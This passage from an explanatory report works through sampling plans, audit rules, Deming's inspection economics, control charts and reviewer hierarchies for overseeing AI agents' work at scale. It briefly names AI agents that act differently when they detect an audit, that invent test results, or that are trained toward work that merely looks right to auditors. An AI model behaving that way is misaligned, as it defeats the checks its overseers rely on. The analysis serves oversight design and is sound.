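The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If human effort H stays at 1 and AI effort X rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. However large X grows, output never passes 1.26. As in Amdahl's law, only more human effort can raise that limit with these weights. The equal weights are an illustration, not an estimate by Demirer and colleagues, and a larger weight on AI effort would raise the limit.

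The estimate does not identify which human step is the bottleneck. It could be review, deciding what to build, testing with customers or coordinating with other teams. Release counts can understate output, since a team on a fixed schedule can put more into each release without releasing more often. The study also covered four major app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise. Some of the extra software may have lacked users, which more reviewers would not have changed.

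He and colleagues had no release records, so the company's doubled pull requests may also have shrunk by the time they reached customers.

### How far output passed the ceiling

The company's own figures allow a rough estimate of where its ceiling was. Suppose it had insisted that people comment on 39% of pull requests, as they did before the surge. The 65 commented reviews in the table would then have supported about 167 pull requests, an increase of 1.7 times instead of 3.1. Nearly half of the April 2026 volume was above that level, and it got through because people approved more of it silently or left it to machines. (The estimate is this report's and treats comments as the measure of depth.)

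The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, fewer than a full-time engineer has time for. The target counted merged pull requests, so reviewing a colleague's code did not help an engineer meet it. A company that also set a target for reviews might have raised the ceiling considerably, though it would have produced somewhat less new code.

The old review standard may also have been stricter than necessary. Many small changes may never have needed a human comment, and the flat revert rates are as consistent with that explanation as with harm accumulating unseen. Telling the two apart would take several years of incident and defect records, or tests with planted faults at each depth of review.

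## Checking a sample instead of every task

When results arrive faster than people can read them, some go unread. A team can plan for this by reading only a small random sample and deciding beforehand what to do if it finds a fault. It can then calculate how much it can infer about the rest from that sample.

### Dodge and Romig's sampling plans

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how to inspect a sample instead of every part at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the Bell telephone system, for factories where inspecting every part cost too much. Their *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) showed how a buyer could decide, at the least inspection expense, whether to accept a batch of parts. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans that the Bell System had been using. The US military applied the method to bullets in the Second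 World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing them all would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

An inspector judges a lot, which is a batch of results from a common source, by checking a sample. Suppose agents have corrected 1,000 help pages after a product change, and an editor treats them as one lot. She chooses a sample size, n, of 50 and an acceptance number, c, of 1, which is the largest number of faulty pages the sample can contain for her to accept the lot. She then draws 50 pages at random and reads them carefully. If she finds at most one faulty page, she corrects any faults she found and publishes all 1,000. If she finds two or more, she reads the other 950 as well and corrects every fault.

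If a share p of the pages is faulty, the chance that the lot passes is the chance of drawing no faulty pages plus the chance of drawing exactly one:

chance of passing = (1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49

At a fault rate of 1%, the two terms are 0.605 and 0.306, so the lot passes about 91% of the time. At 8% they are 0.015 and 0.067, and it passes about 8% of the time. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.)

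The plan can go wrong in two ways. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot that is good enough, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one that is too bad. If the editor considers 1% acceptable and 8% intolerable, her producer's risk is 9% and her consumer's risk is 8%. According to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, people typically set each between 1% and 20%. The names come from factories that sold parts to one another. Here the editor bears the producer's risk, since wrongly rejecting a lot means she reads 950 pages that hardly needed it, and her customers bear the consumer's risk.

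The average number of pages she reads per lot is the 50 in the sample plus 950 times the chance of rejection.

| Pages faulty when the agents finish | Chance the lot passes | Pages she reads, on average | Pages still faulty afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 135 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 74% | 301 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 40% | 620 | 1.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 921 | 0.6% |

She reads about a seventh of the pages at a 1% fault rate and well over half at 4%, so sampling saves a lot of time only when the agents are good. The last column rises and then falls because a worse lot is more likely to get a full reading. The share of faulty pages she publishes averages no more than about 1.6% over many lots, however bad the agents' work is. Dodge and Romig introduced this kind of limit in 1927 for buyers who cared more about average quality than about any single lot.

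They also offered plans with two samples, in which an unclear first result leads to a second draw instead of a rejection. These cut inspection by more than 10% in most of the cases they found useful, and by as much as half in some. But the second draw interrupts other work, so a single sample was often cheaper overall. A reviewer would also lose time to a second draw if she had to remember what a lot was about before reading more of it.

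### How many checks it takes to find a fault

Sometimes a reviewer only wants to know whether a certain kind of fault occurs at all. If a share p of the results is faulty, a randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance P of finding at least one fault is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for n gives the number of checks she needs:

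n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of results are faulty, it takes 45 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault (ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 ≈ 44.9, rounded up).

| Fault rate | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Time for the 95% chance, at 7 minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 35 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 349 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 3,495 hours |

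The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault is about 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks.

If a reviewer checks a random sample of 299 results and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more she would have had at most a 5% chance of drawing so clean a sample. Some of the unchecked results may still be faulty.

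### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the size of the lot. When 1% of the results are faulty, each random draw has a 1% chance of hitting a fault, whether the lot holds ten thousand results or ten million. The size matters only when the sample takes up a large part of the lot, and then the reviewer needs fewer checks. In a lot of 500 with five faulty results, she needs 225 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, instead of the 299 the formula gives.

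Dodge and Romig's tables follow the same pattern. For parts from a process with hardly any faults, where the buyer wants to stop lots that are 5% faulty, the tables give samples of 30 parts from a lot of 50, 45 from a lot of 1,000 and 75 from a lot of 100,000. The sample from the largest lot is bigger and may contain one fault, mainly because rejecting that lot by mistake would mean inspecting all 100,000 parts.

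Sampling relaxes the oversight ceiling because the time people need for checking grows with the number of lots instead of the number of results. The security vendor would need about 1,135 reviewers to check all 77,800 of its daily email verdicts. If it treated each day's verdicts as one lot and checked a sample of 299, it would need four or five reviewers, even if the volume doubled. The reduction is that large only because one specification covers every email.

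The vendor would also have to care about the fault rate, not the number of faults. A fault rate just under 1% means up to 778 wrong verdicts a day, and if volume rose tenfold, the same clean sample would be compatible with up to 7,780. Suppose the vendor could tolerate no more than ten wrong verdicts in a lot of any size. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one when there are ten, its reviewers would have to read about 26% of every lot, so their work would grow with volume again.

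A team also can't make its lots as large as it likes. Dodge and Romig wanted each lot to contain only pieces made under essentially the same conditions. If a company switches to a new model on Wednesday, the week's output is two lots and needs two samples.

### How financial auditors choose what to examine

Auditors cannot read every transaction of a large company either, and their rules cover problems that a parts inspector can ignore, such as some transactions mattering far more than others. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor should individually examine every item for which she cannot justify the risk of sampling, for instance because a single error could be big enough to matter by itself. She can then divide the rest into groups of similar items and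 sample each group, which may reduce the number she has to examine.

The editor could treat her 1,000 pages the same way. Say 40 of them tell customers how to delete an account or change a payment method, and a mistake in those could do real damage. She reads all 40, then 59 of the other 960 at random. Those 99 checks take less than 12 hours, compared with 117 hours for all the pages. If she finds no faults in the 59, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the ordinary pages are faulty.

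An auditor who finds errors in a sample must project them to the items she did not examine. PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who examines 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Her sample is a twentieth of the total, so she projects an overstatement of $60,000 and compares that with the amount she can tolerate. Reviewers of agents' work can easily forget this step. If the editor finds two faulty pages among the 59, she should expect about 33 among the 960, so correcting only those two before publishing would leave around 31 faulty pages online.

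When auditors expect a problem to be very rare, they may use discovery sampling, which AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes as a way to find out whether a problem such as fraud occurs at least once. It is a plan with c set to 0, and the detection formula gives the sample size. PCAOB gives a similar example for tests of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from the rule and finds none in 60 payments, she may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The formula supports this conclusion, since at a true rate of 5% she would find no departures in 60 payments less than 5% of the time. If she finds two, she may conclude that the risk is too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but at a true rate of 5% she would find two or fewer about 42% of the time.

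Several of the standard's other instructions carry over to agents. An auditor looking for transactions that the company left out of its books has to sample from another source, such as shipping documents. Likewise, a reviewer looking for requests that an agent silently dropped has to sample from the list of requests, not from finished tasks. If an auditor of controls cannot examine an item she selected, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, she should ordinarily count it as a departure from the rule, and a team could do the same when an agent's log is missing. The auditor also has to consider what caused each error, since fraud calls for a broader inquiry than an honest mistake of the same size. Similarly, an agent that invents a test result deserves more attention than one that gets a date wrong.

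### Where AI work breaks the assumptions

Dodge and Romig had in mind similar articles coming off a production line more or less continuously. Thousands of help pages or email verdicts fit that description reasonably well, but AI agents' work differs in ways that can make a clean sample misleading.

A thousand AI tasks that share a model, an instruction and a set of tools can all go wrong for the same reason. A random sample is still good evidence about the lot it came from, and a fault in every task would show up at the first check. But a shared cause can appear overnight, when the vendor updates the model or someone edits the instruction. A record of clean lots is therefore weaker evidence about the next lot than it would be for fifty human writers, who make different mistakes and whose overall fault rate tends to stay steady from week to week.

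Shared causes of error do more harm when the sample is not truly random. Recalling what a task was about takes time, so a reviewer may prefer to read ten pages from each of five agents' sessions instead of one page from each of 50. Suppose 5% of sessions go wrong, and each session gets either all its pages right or all of them wrong. Reading ten pages from a session is then no more informative than reading one, so her chance of finding a fault falls from 92% to 23%.

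A shared fault may also affect only one kind of task. Suppose an agent misstates the refund rules for one country, which come up in four pages of each 1,000-page lot. A sample of 50 pages misses all four about 81% of the time. But the mistake recurs in each new lot, so over ten lots the reviewer has an 87% chance of finding it at least once, and she can then search for every other page about that country. She can learn more from one mistake by an agent than from one mistake among fifty writers, provided she asks what caused it.

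Some faults, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, are so harmful that even one is unacceptable. If a lot contains one such fault, the chance that a sample includes it equals the share of the lot sampled, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the lot. One person would need about 437 working days just to find out whether the fault occurs as often as once in 10,000 tasks. Dodge and Romig warned that features of vital importance might be unsuitable for sampling when an inspector could examine every piece, and PCAOB's rule about items to examine individually has the same purpose. Both depend on people knowing in advance which items are dangerous. For agents, permissions partly solve this problem. Nobody has to check for deletions if the agent cannot delete anything, so a team can reserve full checking for tasks whose permissions allow serious damage.

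Sampling also requires that work be held until the check is finished. The factory held each lot until the inspector had finished with the sample, so she could still replace the bad pieces in the rest. An agent that sends emails or pays refunds has already acted by the time anyone audits it. If it pays 1,000 refunds a day and a clerk reads 50 the next morning, she can stop the agent when she finds a bad sample, but that does not bring back the money. The company can hold refunds overnight so that the clerk can block the lot, though customers then wait a day. It can't hold results where speed is the purpose of the work, and doing so is difficult when other agents build on them within minutes. Bodkin and colleagues point out that in AI research, flaws that get into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and are expensive to remove because the developer has to train the model again.

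Dodge and Romig's mathematics assumes an inspector who never overlooks a defect. Suppose the editor notices only half the faults in the pages she reads. A lot with 8% faulty pages then looks to her like one with 4%, and it passes 40% of the time instead of 8%. In the detection formula, the detection rate d multiplies the fault rate:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p × d)

At a 1% fault rate, a reviewer who catches every fault in the work she checks needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. She needs 598 if she catches half the faults and 1,197 if she catches a quarter. The PCAOB acknowledges the same problem for auditors, who may miss an error even if they examine every document. Reviewers catch a smaller share of faults when they are tired or when faults are rare, as they are with good agents.

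Sampling does give the reviewer time to look properly, though. The overloaded reviewer who gave each of 210 results one minute caught about two of the 21 faults. In the same time, she could pick 30 results at random and spend 7 minutes on each. The sample would contain three faults on average, and she would catch 80% of them, or 2.4, which is slightly more than she found by reading everything. More importantly, she would get a better estimate of the fault rate. She would put it at 1% after the hurried review but 8% after the careful sample, which is close to the true 10% and gives her a reason to send the whole lot back.

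All of these calculations also depend on the sampled work being like the rest, so the inference fails if the system can tell when someone is auditing it.

### Whether the prospect of an audit improves the work

An audit can improve even the work that nobody examines, if the people doing it know that someone might. Suppose a contractor saves $50 on a job by skipping a step. The client audits one job in 20, and an audit reveals the omission 80% of the time, so the contractor has a 4% chance of being caught. If he cares only about money, he will do the step when the penalty exceeds $50 / 0.04, or $1,250. In general, a penalty F deters someone who would gain G by cutting a corner if

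a × d × F > G

where a is the share of jobs audited and d the detection rate. With a large enough penalty, a client who audits very few jobs can influence all of them.

Dodge and Romig saw something like this in factories, where a manufacturer whose lots failed the sample had to pay for full inspection, and the extra cost pushed him to find and fix the cause. They thought this pressure would usually keep the average share of defective parts that got through below half the limit the plan guaranteed. They added that fixing the causes of faults controls quality more efficiently than inspection does, an idea the statistician W. Edwards Deming later made the basis of his case against depending on inspection. NIST quotes Dodge explaining in 1942 that inspectors should examine more when recent quality had been poor and less when it had been good, to encourage producers to control their own processes.

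The evidence about individuals is less direct. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make research staff check more, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But feeling accountable differs from facing a small chance of an audit, and the experiment does not show how small that chance can be before people ignore it.

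An AI agent has no obvious counterpart to the contractor's $1,250. It earns nothing and, unless its operator keeps a record for it, retains nothing between tasks, so a penalty next week gives it no reason to take more care today. A developer can instead train the next version of the model on audit findings, which may lower the fault rate but can also reward work that merely looks right to auditors. A company that rents the model can usually only change the model's instructions or switch vendors.

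An operator could tell the agent that someone may audit its work. This might help, because models learn from text written by people, who do react to audits. A team could test the warning by adding it to a random half of its tasks and comparing the fault rates. Even if it helped, the agent would face no penalty for failing an audit, and the effect could disappear with the next model.

Penalties still work on the people and companies around the agent. A vendor that must refund the price of a whole lot when a sample fails has the same reason to fix its process as Dodge and Romig's manufacturer. An employee who approves an agent's work can be asked to explain it.

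### Audits of human understanding

In 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which auditors would sample contributions by an AI company's employees, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The company passes if each important part of a contribution is understood by at least one of the people responsible for it. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

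Auditors could do only a limited number of audits in a period, and each part of the company would have to give them only a limited amount of time. Within those limits, auditors could pick contributions for their importance or novelty, because automated measures suggested that people had hardly looked at them, or to cover every part of the company. Bodkin and colleagues want some of the audits to be random, or spread at random across departments. Only these audits can show whether understanding is declining over time, because work chosen for looking suspicious will fail more often than the rest. After studying a contribution, auditors could skip the meeting and write a short report explaining why, unless the contribution was chosen at random.

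The people responsible would get short notice of the meeting, to keep them from learning the material just beforehand. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes, and they could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Auditors would judge whether the team understood the work when it accepted it, and would grade the result as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

After a conditional pass, the manager responsible would have a deadline to close the gap, and the auditors would return to verify it. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until an executive had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the department would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review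 board, but the restrictions would stay in force in the meantime. Individuals would face no discipline and no mark on their performance reviews, so they would have less reason to hide what they did not understand.

Bodkin and colleagues use the detection formula to work out how many audits are needed. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 90% chance takes 45 audits and a 99% chance takes 90. At such low failure rates, they say, auditors must rely on warning signs to find problems early.

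Finding a failure in 17 audits, however, hardly distinguishes a company where 25% of contributions would fail from one where only 5% would, because the second company still has a 58% chance of at least one failure. Two or more failures would occur 95% of the time at the 25% rate and 21% of the time at the 5% rate. A company that wanted to know how widespread the problem was would therefore do better to tolerate one failure (an acceptance number of 1, as in Dodge and Romig's plans) than to treat the first as proof of a general decline. After a first failure, Bodkin and colleagues propose only closer scrutiny and the pause on the contribution itself, which fits these odds.

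No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature and suggest a pilot without binding consequences. They also worry that the few organisations qualified to do the audits could be reluctant to report failures because they depend on the AI companies' cooperation. The companies might weaken the rules under competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise covers testing what the staff understand.

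The 17 meetings would take at most about 26 hours a quarter. Preparation could take much longer, because auditors have to learn each audited contribution well enough to question its makers. The auditors' total time depends on the number of audits, not on how much the agents produce. The researchers, however, have to understand every contribution they accept, because any of them might be audited, so the time they need grows with each one.

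## Deming's case for fixing the process instead of inspecting the product

When a lot of help pages fails its sample, the editor reads the whole lot and corrects the faults. The next lot will probably contain just as many, because she hasn't changed how the agents produce the pages. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who began lecturing to Japanese managers and engineers on quality in 1950, thought companies put too much effort into catching bad products and too little into changing how they made them. His book *Out of the Crisis* (1986) gives managers 14 points of advice. The third, in the wording of *Deming's 14 Points*, is to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and build quality in from the start.

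### Why inspection comes too late

Inspecting a part doesn't improve it, because the factory has already made it well or badly. In a passage the Deming Institute reproduces, Deming called inspection to improve quality "too late, ineffective, costly". He compared the usual practice to burning toast and then scraping it, according to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*. He also thought that using several inspectors in a row divides responsibility, because each relies on the next.

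Harold Dodge, who helped invent the sampling plans, held the same view. Hunter notes in *Inspection is too late* that Deming credited Dodge with the remark that nobody can inspect quality into a product. Hunter still finds inspection useful for collecting data, which can show that a process has gone wrong or that an attempt to improve it has worked. Deming also accepted full inspection in extreme cases, such as those involving safety.

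### The all-or-none rule

For ordinary cases Deming had a rule about when checking pays. Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, k2 the cost of a fault that gets through, and p the fault rate. Someone who checks a share f of the items pays k1 for each of those, and k2 for each fault among the rest. Her average cost per item is

f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2 = p × k2 + f × (k1 − p × k2)

Replacing a faulty item costs the same whether she finds it early or late, so that cost drops out of the comparison. If p is below k1/k2, the last bracket is positive and every extra check adds to the cost, so she should check nothing. If p is above k1/k2, every extra check saves money, so she should check everything. Checking a fixed fraction is never cheaper than the better of these two options.

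Suppose a check of a help page costs $4 of the editor's time, and a faulty page that reaches customers costs $200 in complaints and corrections. The break-even fault rate is 4/200, or 2%. For 1,000 pages the costs are as follows. (Worked figures without a named source are illustrative.)

| Faulty pages | Check none | Check half | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
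| 2% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 |

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two examples from Deming's book. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a faulty circuit cost $30, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of the circuits were faulty. Only 0.015% were, and the tests wasted nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would save money if more than 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so it was worth checking every transaction.

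Deming's calculation assumes that the check finds every fault. If the editor notices only a share d of them, a check saves d × p × k2 on average, and the break-even fault rate rises to k1/(d × k2). When d is 50%, the break-even rate doubles to 4%. The more faults the editor misses, the stronger the case for leaving results unchecked, or for improving the agents until they need less checking.

The cost k1 also exceeds the editor's wages once she has reached the oversight ceiling, because each page she checks leaves another unchecked. She then needs to compare how much each kind of check saves on average. Checking a page about deleting accounts, with a 1% fault rate and a cost of $2,000 per fault, saves up to $20. Checking a page about a product's new name, with a 3% fault rate and a cost of $200 per fault, saves up to $6. Both are above the $4 threshold, but if she has time for only one kind,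 she should check the pages about deleting accounts.

### What a sample shows when the process is stable

Deming's objection to sampling each lot rests on a theorem that the statistician Alexander Mood published in 1943. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, works through the proof. Suppose a process turns out faulty items independently of one another at a fixed rate p. If an inspector finds r faults in a sample of n from a lot of N, the number she should expect in the whole lot is

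r + (N − n) × p

The second term, the expected number of faults in the unsampled items, does not depend on r. Each unread item has the same chance of being faulty whatever she found in the sample, just as a run of heads does not change the odds on the next toss of a fair coin.

If the agents have a steady fault rate of 1%, the 950 help pages outside a sample of 50 contain 9.5 faults on average, however many the editor found in her sample. The plan that rejects a lot with two or more faults in the sample rejects about 9% of lots by chance. Each time, she spends $3,800 reading the other 950 pages to prevent about $1,900 of damage. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) points out that when all lots are of the same quality, the accepted ones are no better than the rejected ones.

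A sample gives some information about its lot, because faults in the sample are also faults in the lot. Sampling 50 pages out of 1,000 removes 5% of the variance in an estimate of the lot's total. Some writers have claimed that a sample gives no information about the lot, and Barnett wrote his report to refute an article that made this mistake. The theorem applies only if p is fixed and known. An editor who has no record of the agents' past work learns about p from the sample, so she is right to use its faults to estimate those in the pages she has not read.

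### Control charts

Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) separates studies that count something that already exists, such as an inventory a buyer has to price, from studies that guide action on a process to improve what it makes next. A sample from a lot can show whether to accept that lot. To judge whether the process has changed, statisticians use a control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart (1931) listed a lower cost of inspection first among the advantages of control.

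For faulty items, the chart plots the share found in each regular sample and draws a limit above the usual rate:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the editor reads 100 random pages every week, which takes almost 12 hours, and the long-run fault rate is 1%. The limit is just under 4%, so four or more faulty pages are a signal to investigate. Chance alone produces such a week about once a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, she has a 74% chance of seeing the signal in the first week. A rise to 3% takes about three weeks on average to detect. As with lots, her reading time stays the same as the volume grows, but more faulty pages go out during those three weeks.

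The chart also helps to locate the cause. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, distinguishes special causes, which affect a particular worker or machine, from common causes, which belong to the system and affect everyone in it. In his example, 20 workers did the same operation, and their fault rates varied around 2% by no more than chance would explain. None of them could do better by trying harder, because only management could change the materials, the machines or the procedure. From experience rather than measurement, he roughly estimated that about 94% of troubles belong to the system.

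A stable process can still produce poor results. Deming describes a skilled worker who printed the figures on the dials of instruments made by 100 others. Each misprint was expensive, and her manager insisted that she could have made every faulty dial correctly. But her weekly number of faults was in statistical control, and Deming concluded that she could not reduce it. The manager could accept that number or develop a different way of printing dials. Blaming her would only have led to what Deming called frantic and chaotic adjustments, which tend to cause more faults.

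Changing the conditions can also increase how many items each inspector can check reliably. In another of Deming's cases, calculations showed that the best workload for the required reliability was 60 items per inspector per day. At that rate, the company could hardly have found enough inspectors, or room for them. A statistician suggested better controls for supervision and some physical changes, and after a trial the best workload had tripled. The ceiling on human oversight of AI also depends on conditions, some of which managers can change.

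### Objections to the rule

Most of the disagreement is about how often p is stable and known. Suppose nine in ten lots of help pages have a fault rate of 1%, but a broken tool raises it to 10% in the other lot, and the editor can't tell beforehand which lot is which. A sample of 50 pages now helps her predict the fault rate in the rest of the lot. In lots that fail the sample, about 5.9% of the unread pages are faulty on average, compared with 1.0% in lots that pass. At the costs above, checking nothing averages $3,800 a lot and checking everything costs $4,000, but sampling and then reading the rejected lots costs about $2,500. Deming's rule, applied to the average fault rate of 1.9%, would have her check nothing.

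A manager who relied on the rule alone would also need figures that companies seldom have. Puntel objects that even estimating p takes a good deal of inspection, and that the estimate must be updated regularly because p changes. The costs come from several departments, and the answer can reverse depending on which costs are included. An unsure analyst will tend to overstate k2, which pushes the rule toward inspecting everything. Puntel therefore keeps sampling as a safeguard in case a well-run process slips or a reliable supplier has a problem. Deming's own version leaves some room for this. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means checking often enough to know that the supplier's process is in control.

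Puntel adds that critics of sampling recommend control charts, which also rely on samples and so are subject to Mood's theorem in the same way. This objection is weaker because control charts use samples to estimate p over time, not to judge the unread part of one lot. Barnett's proof shows that a sample drawn from a lot estimates p as well as one drawn straight from the process.

Very low fault rates also take time to achieve. Some car-parts makers can deliver a million consecutive parts without a defect, but Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, says this takes outstanding suppliers with mature processes in mature industries. He argues that a high-tech company with mature processes has obsolete products. AI agents are more like high-tech products than like car parts.

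Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes that car makers still test every engine. He objects that Deming did not separate manual inspection from automated testing, which gives consistent results. The distinction matters for software, where an automated test may cost a fraction of a cent. If a test costs $0.002 to run and a missed fault costs $200, the break-even fault rate is one in 100,000, so Deming's own rule calls for running the test on everything unless faults are rarer than that.

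### Agents as a process

The process that produces an agent's work includes the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the tests its results must pass. Before people can rely on this process instead of checking each result, they have to qualify it by measuring its fault rate on realistic tasks and confirming that the rate holds steady over several batches. Sanden, the company in Puntel's thesis, similarly required its suppliers to show that, for every critical dimension, the average part was at least five standard deviations inside the nearest limit. Sanden still inspected deliveries because it did not yet trust its suppliers enough to stop.

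If an editor reads 149 random pages and finds none faulty, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all pages are faulty. The reading takes more than 17 hours. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test 78% of the time, so showing that a good agent is below 2% may take several hundred checks. Afterwards she needs only enough weekly checks to keep the chart going and a count of the tasks the agent completes. Deming came across a factory that had computerised records of each worker's faulty items but not of how many items each had made. A team that logs its agents' failures but not how much work they did has the same gap.

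What she should change depends on whether the cause is special or common. If one session produced six bad pages because it opened an outdated file, she can correct the pages and remove the file. If every session gets 2% of pages wrong in varied ways, restarting the agents or telling them to be careful is unlikely to help. She has to change the instructions, add a test or give the agents better source material. Adding a rule to the instructions after every odd result is the kind of adjustment Deming warned against, since each new rule may disturb work that was going well. Mathews's advice to turn human corrections into tests or written rules is closer to Deming's, if the corrections address recurring faults.

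A company that rents its model can change everything in the process except the model. In Deming's terms, the model comes from a supplier, and only the supplier can reduce the model's steady faults. The company can still send the supplier its charts or switch to another supplier.

Faults also accumulate when agents build on one another's results. If each of five agents in a chain introduces a fault into 2% of the items, about 9.6% of the finished items are faulty. Deming called the multiplying effect of faulty intermediate parts "astounding" and wanted quality assured at each step, because a careful worker who receives bad material still produces a bad product.

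At $4 a check, the break-even rate for a fault that would cost $1 million, such as wiping a customer's database, is one in 250,000. Showing that an agent stays below that rate would take about 750,000 checks with no faults found. No team is likely to do this, so under Deming's rule, as with sampling, people have to check every such action or withhold the permission.

### Why an update or a new kind of task ends stability

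The fault rate the editor measured applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools, tests and tasks. When the vendor replaces the model, her chart describes the old process. The new model may be better on average and still misread an instruction that the old one followed, for example by rewriting a whole page when she asked for one corrected sentence. Changing a tool or the instructions can have the same effect. The chart will eventually show a large change, but if the vendor announces an update in advance, she can increase her checks from the day it happens.

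Process control saves more checking when the agents complete more tasks between changes. If they correct 10,000 pages before the next update, the 149 checks cover about 1.5% of the pages. If they correct only 200, she has to read three-quarters of the pages to qualify the new version, and might as well read them all. When updates are frequent, process control therefore works best for large volumes of similar work, and a firm with many small, varied jobs gains little.

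When results are short and easy to compare, a team can avoid most of the review needed to requalify a new model by comparing its results with the old model's. Suppose an email-security team runs both models on the same 10,000 emails, and they give the same verdict on 9,000. The shared verdicts can't include more errors than the old model made in total, and the team already has an estimate of the old model's error rate. A reviewer therefore needs to sample only from the 1,000 emails on which the models disagree. If she reads 59 at random and the new model is right on every one, she can be 95% confident that its overall error rate exceeds the old model's by less than half a percentage point. The method doesn't work for help pages, because two models will almost never write the same page.

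A low overall fault rate can conceal a new kind of task that often goes wrong. Suppose the help-page agents start to receive translation requests, which make up 5% of the work and go wrong 20% of the time, while the fault rate for the other 95% stays at 1%. The overall rate rises to 1.95%, just under the 2% break-even, so checking still seems unnecessary under the rule. Yet the translations go wrong at ten times the break-even rate. Deming listed mixing output from streams with different levels among the common causes of trouble, and the remedy is to keep a separate chart for each kind of task. Somebody first has to notice that translations are a different kind of task, which is easier when people define each task narrowly than when an agent decides for itself what a request covers.

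Changing the checker also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Deming warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that inspection produces only "marks on paper", and that a change of inspectors or apparatus will give different results even on the same items. Software checks more consistently than a person over a long session, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed. But if a company updates its agent and its automated checker on the same day, a fall in the number of flagged results could mean better work or a more lenient checker. The company can find out which by running the new checker on old results with known faults before using it on new work.

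## Layers of human reviewers and escalation of exceptions

Sampling and process control reduce the number of results that people read. A company can also hire more people to read them, but once it has more reviewers than one manager can supervise, it needs more supervisors too.

### The size of the pyramid

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and one person can oversee ten. It needs 1,000 first-line reviewers, 100 people to oversee those reviewers, 10 to oversee the 100, and one at the top, which makes 1,111 people. If N is the number of agents and s is the span, meaning how many agents or people each person oversees, the total is

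N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … ≈ N/(s − 1)

(Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

In the pyramid, nobody oversees more than ten others however many agents the company runs, but doubling the number of agents still doubles the number of reviewers needed. About nine in ten reviewers are in the first line, so removing every layer above it would eliminate only 111 positions. If each reviewer oversaw five others instead of ten, the company would need about 2,500 reviewers.

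If each reviewer oversaw ten agents or ten lower-level reviewers, the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need 3,333 reviewers per shift, nearly as many people as the company employs.

### What gets lost between layers

Economists studied human hierarchies long before AI agents existed. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms cannot grow without limit because the people at the top lose control as layers accumulate. Instructions passed down and information passed up both lose detail along the way. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person passed on what the previous one had told or shown them. In one chain of 18 people, each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, and the last copy was recognisably a cat.

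Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If a is 0.9, the person at the top of the pyramid described earlier gets 90% of what she wants from the 10 people directly below her, 81% from the next layer, 73% from the first-line reviewers and 66% from the agents. Each new layer multiplies the workforce by ten but useful output by only nine.

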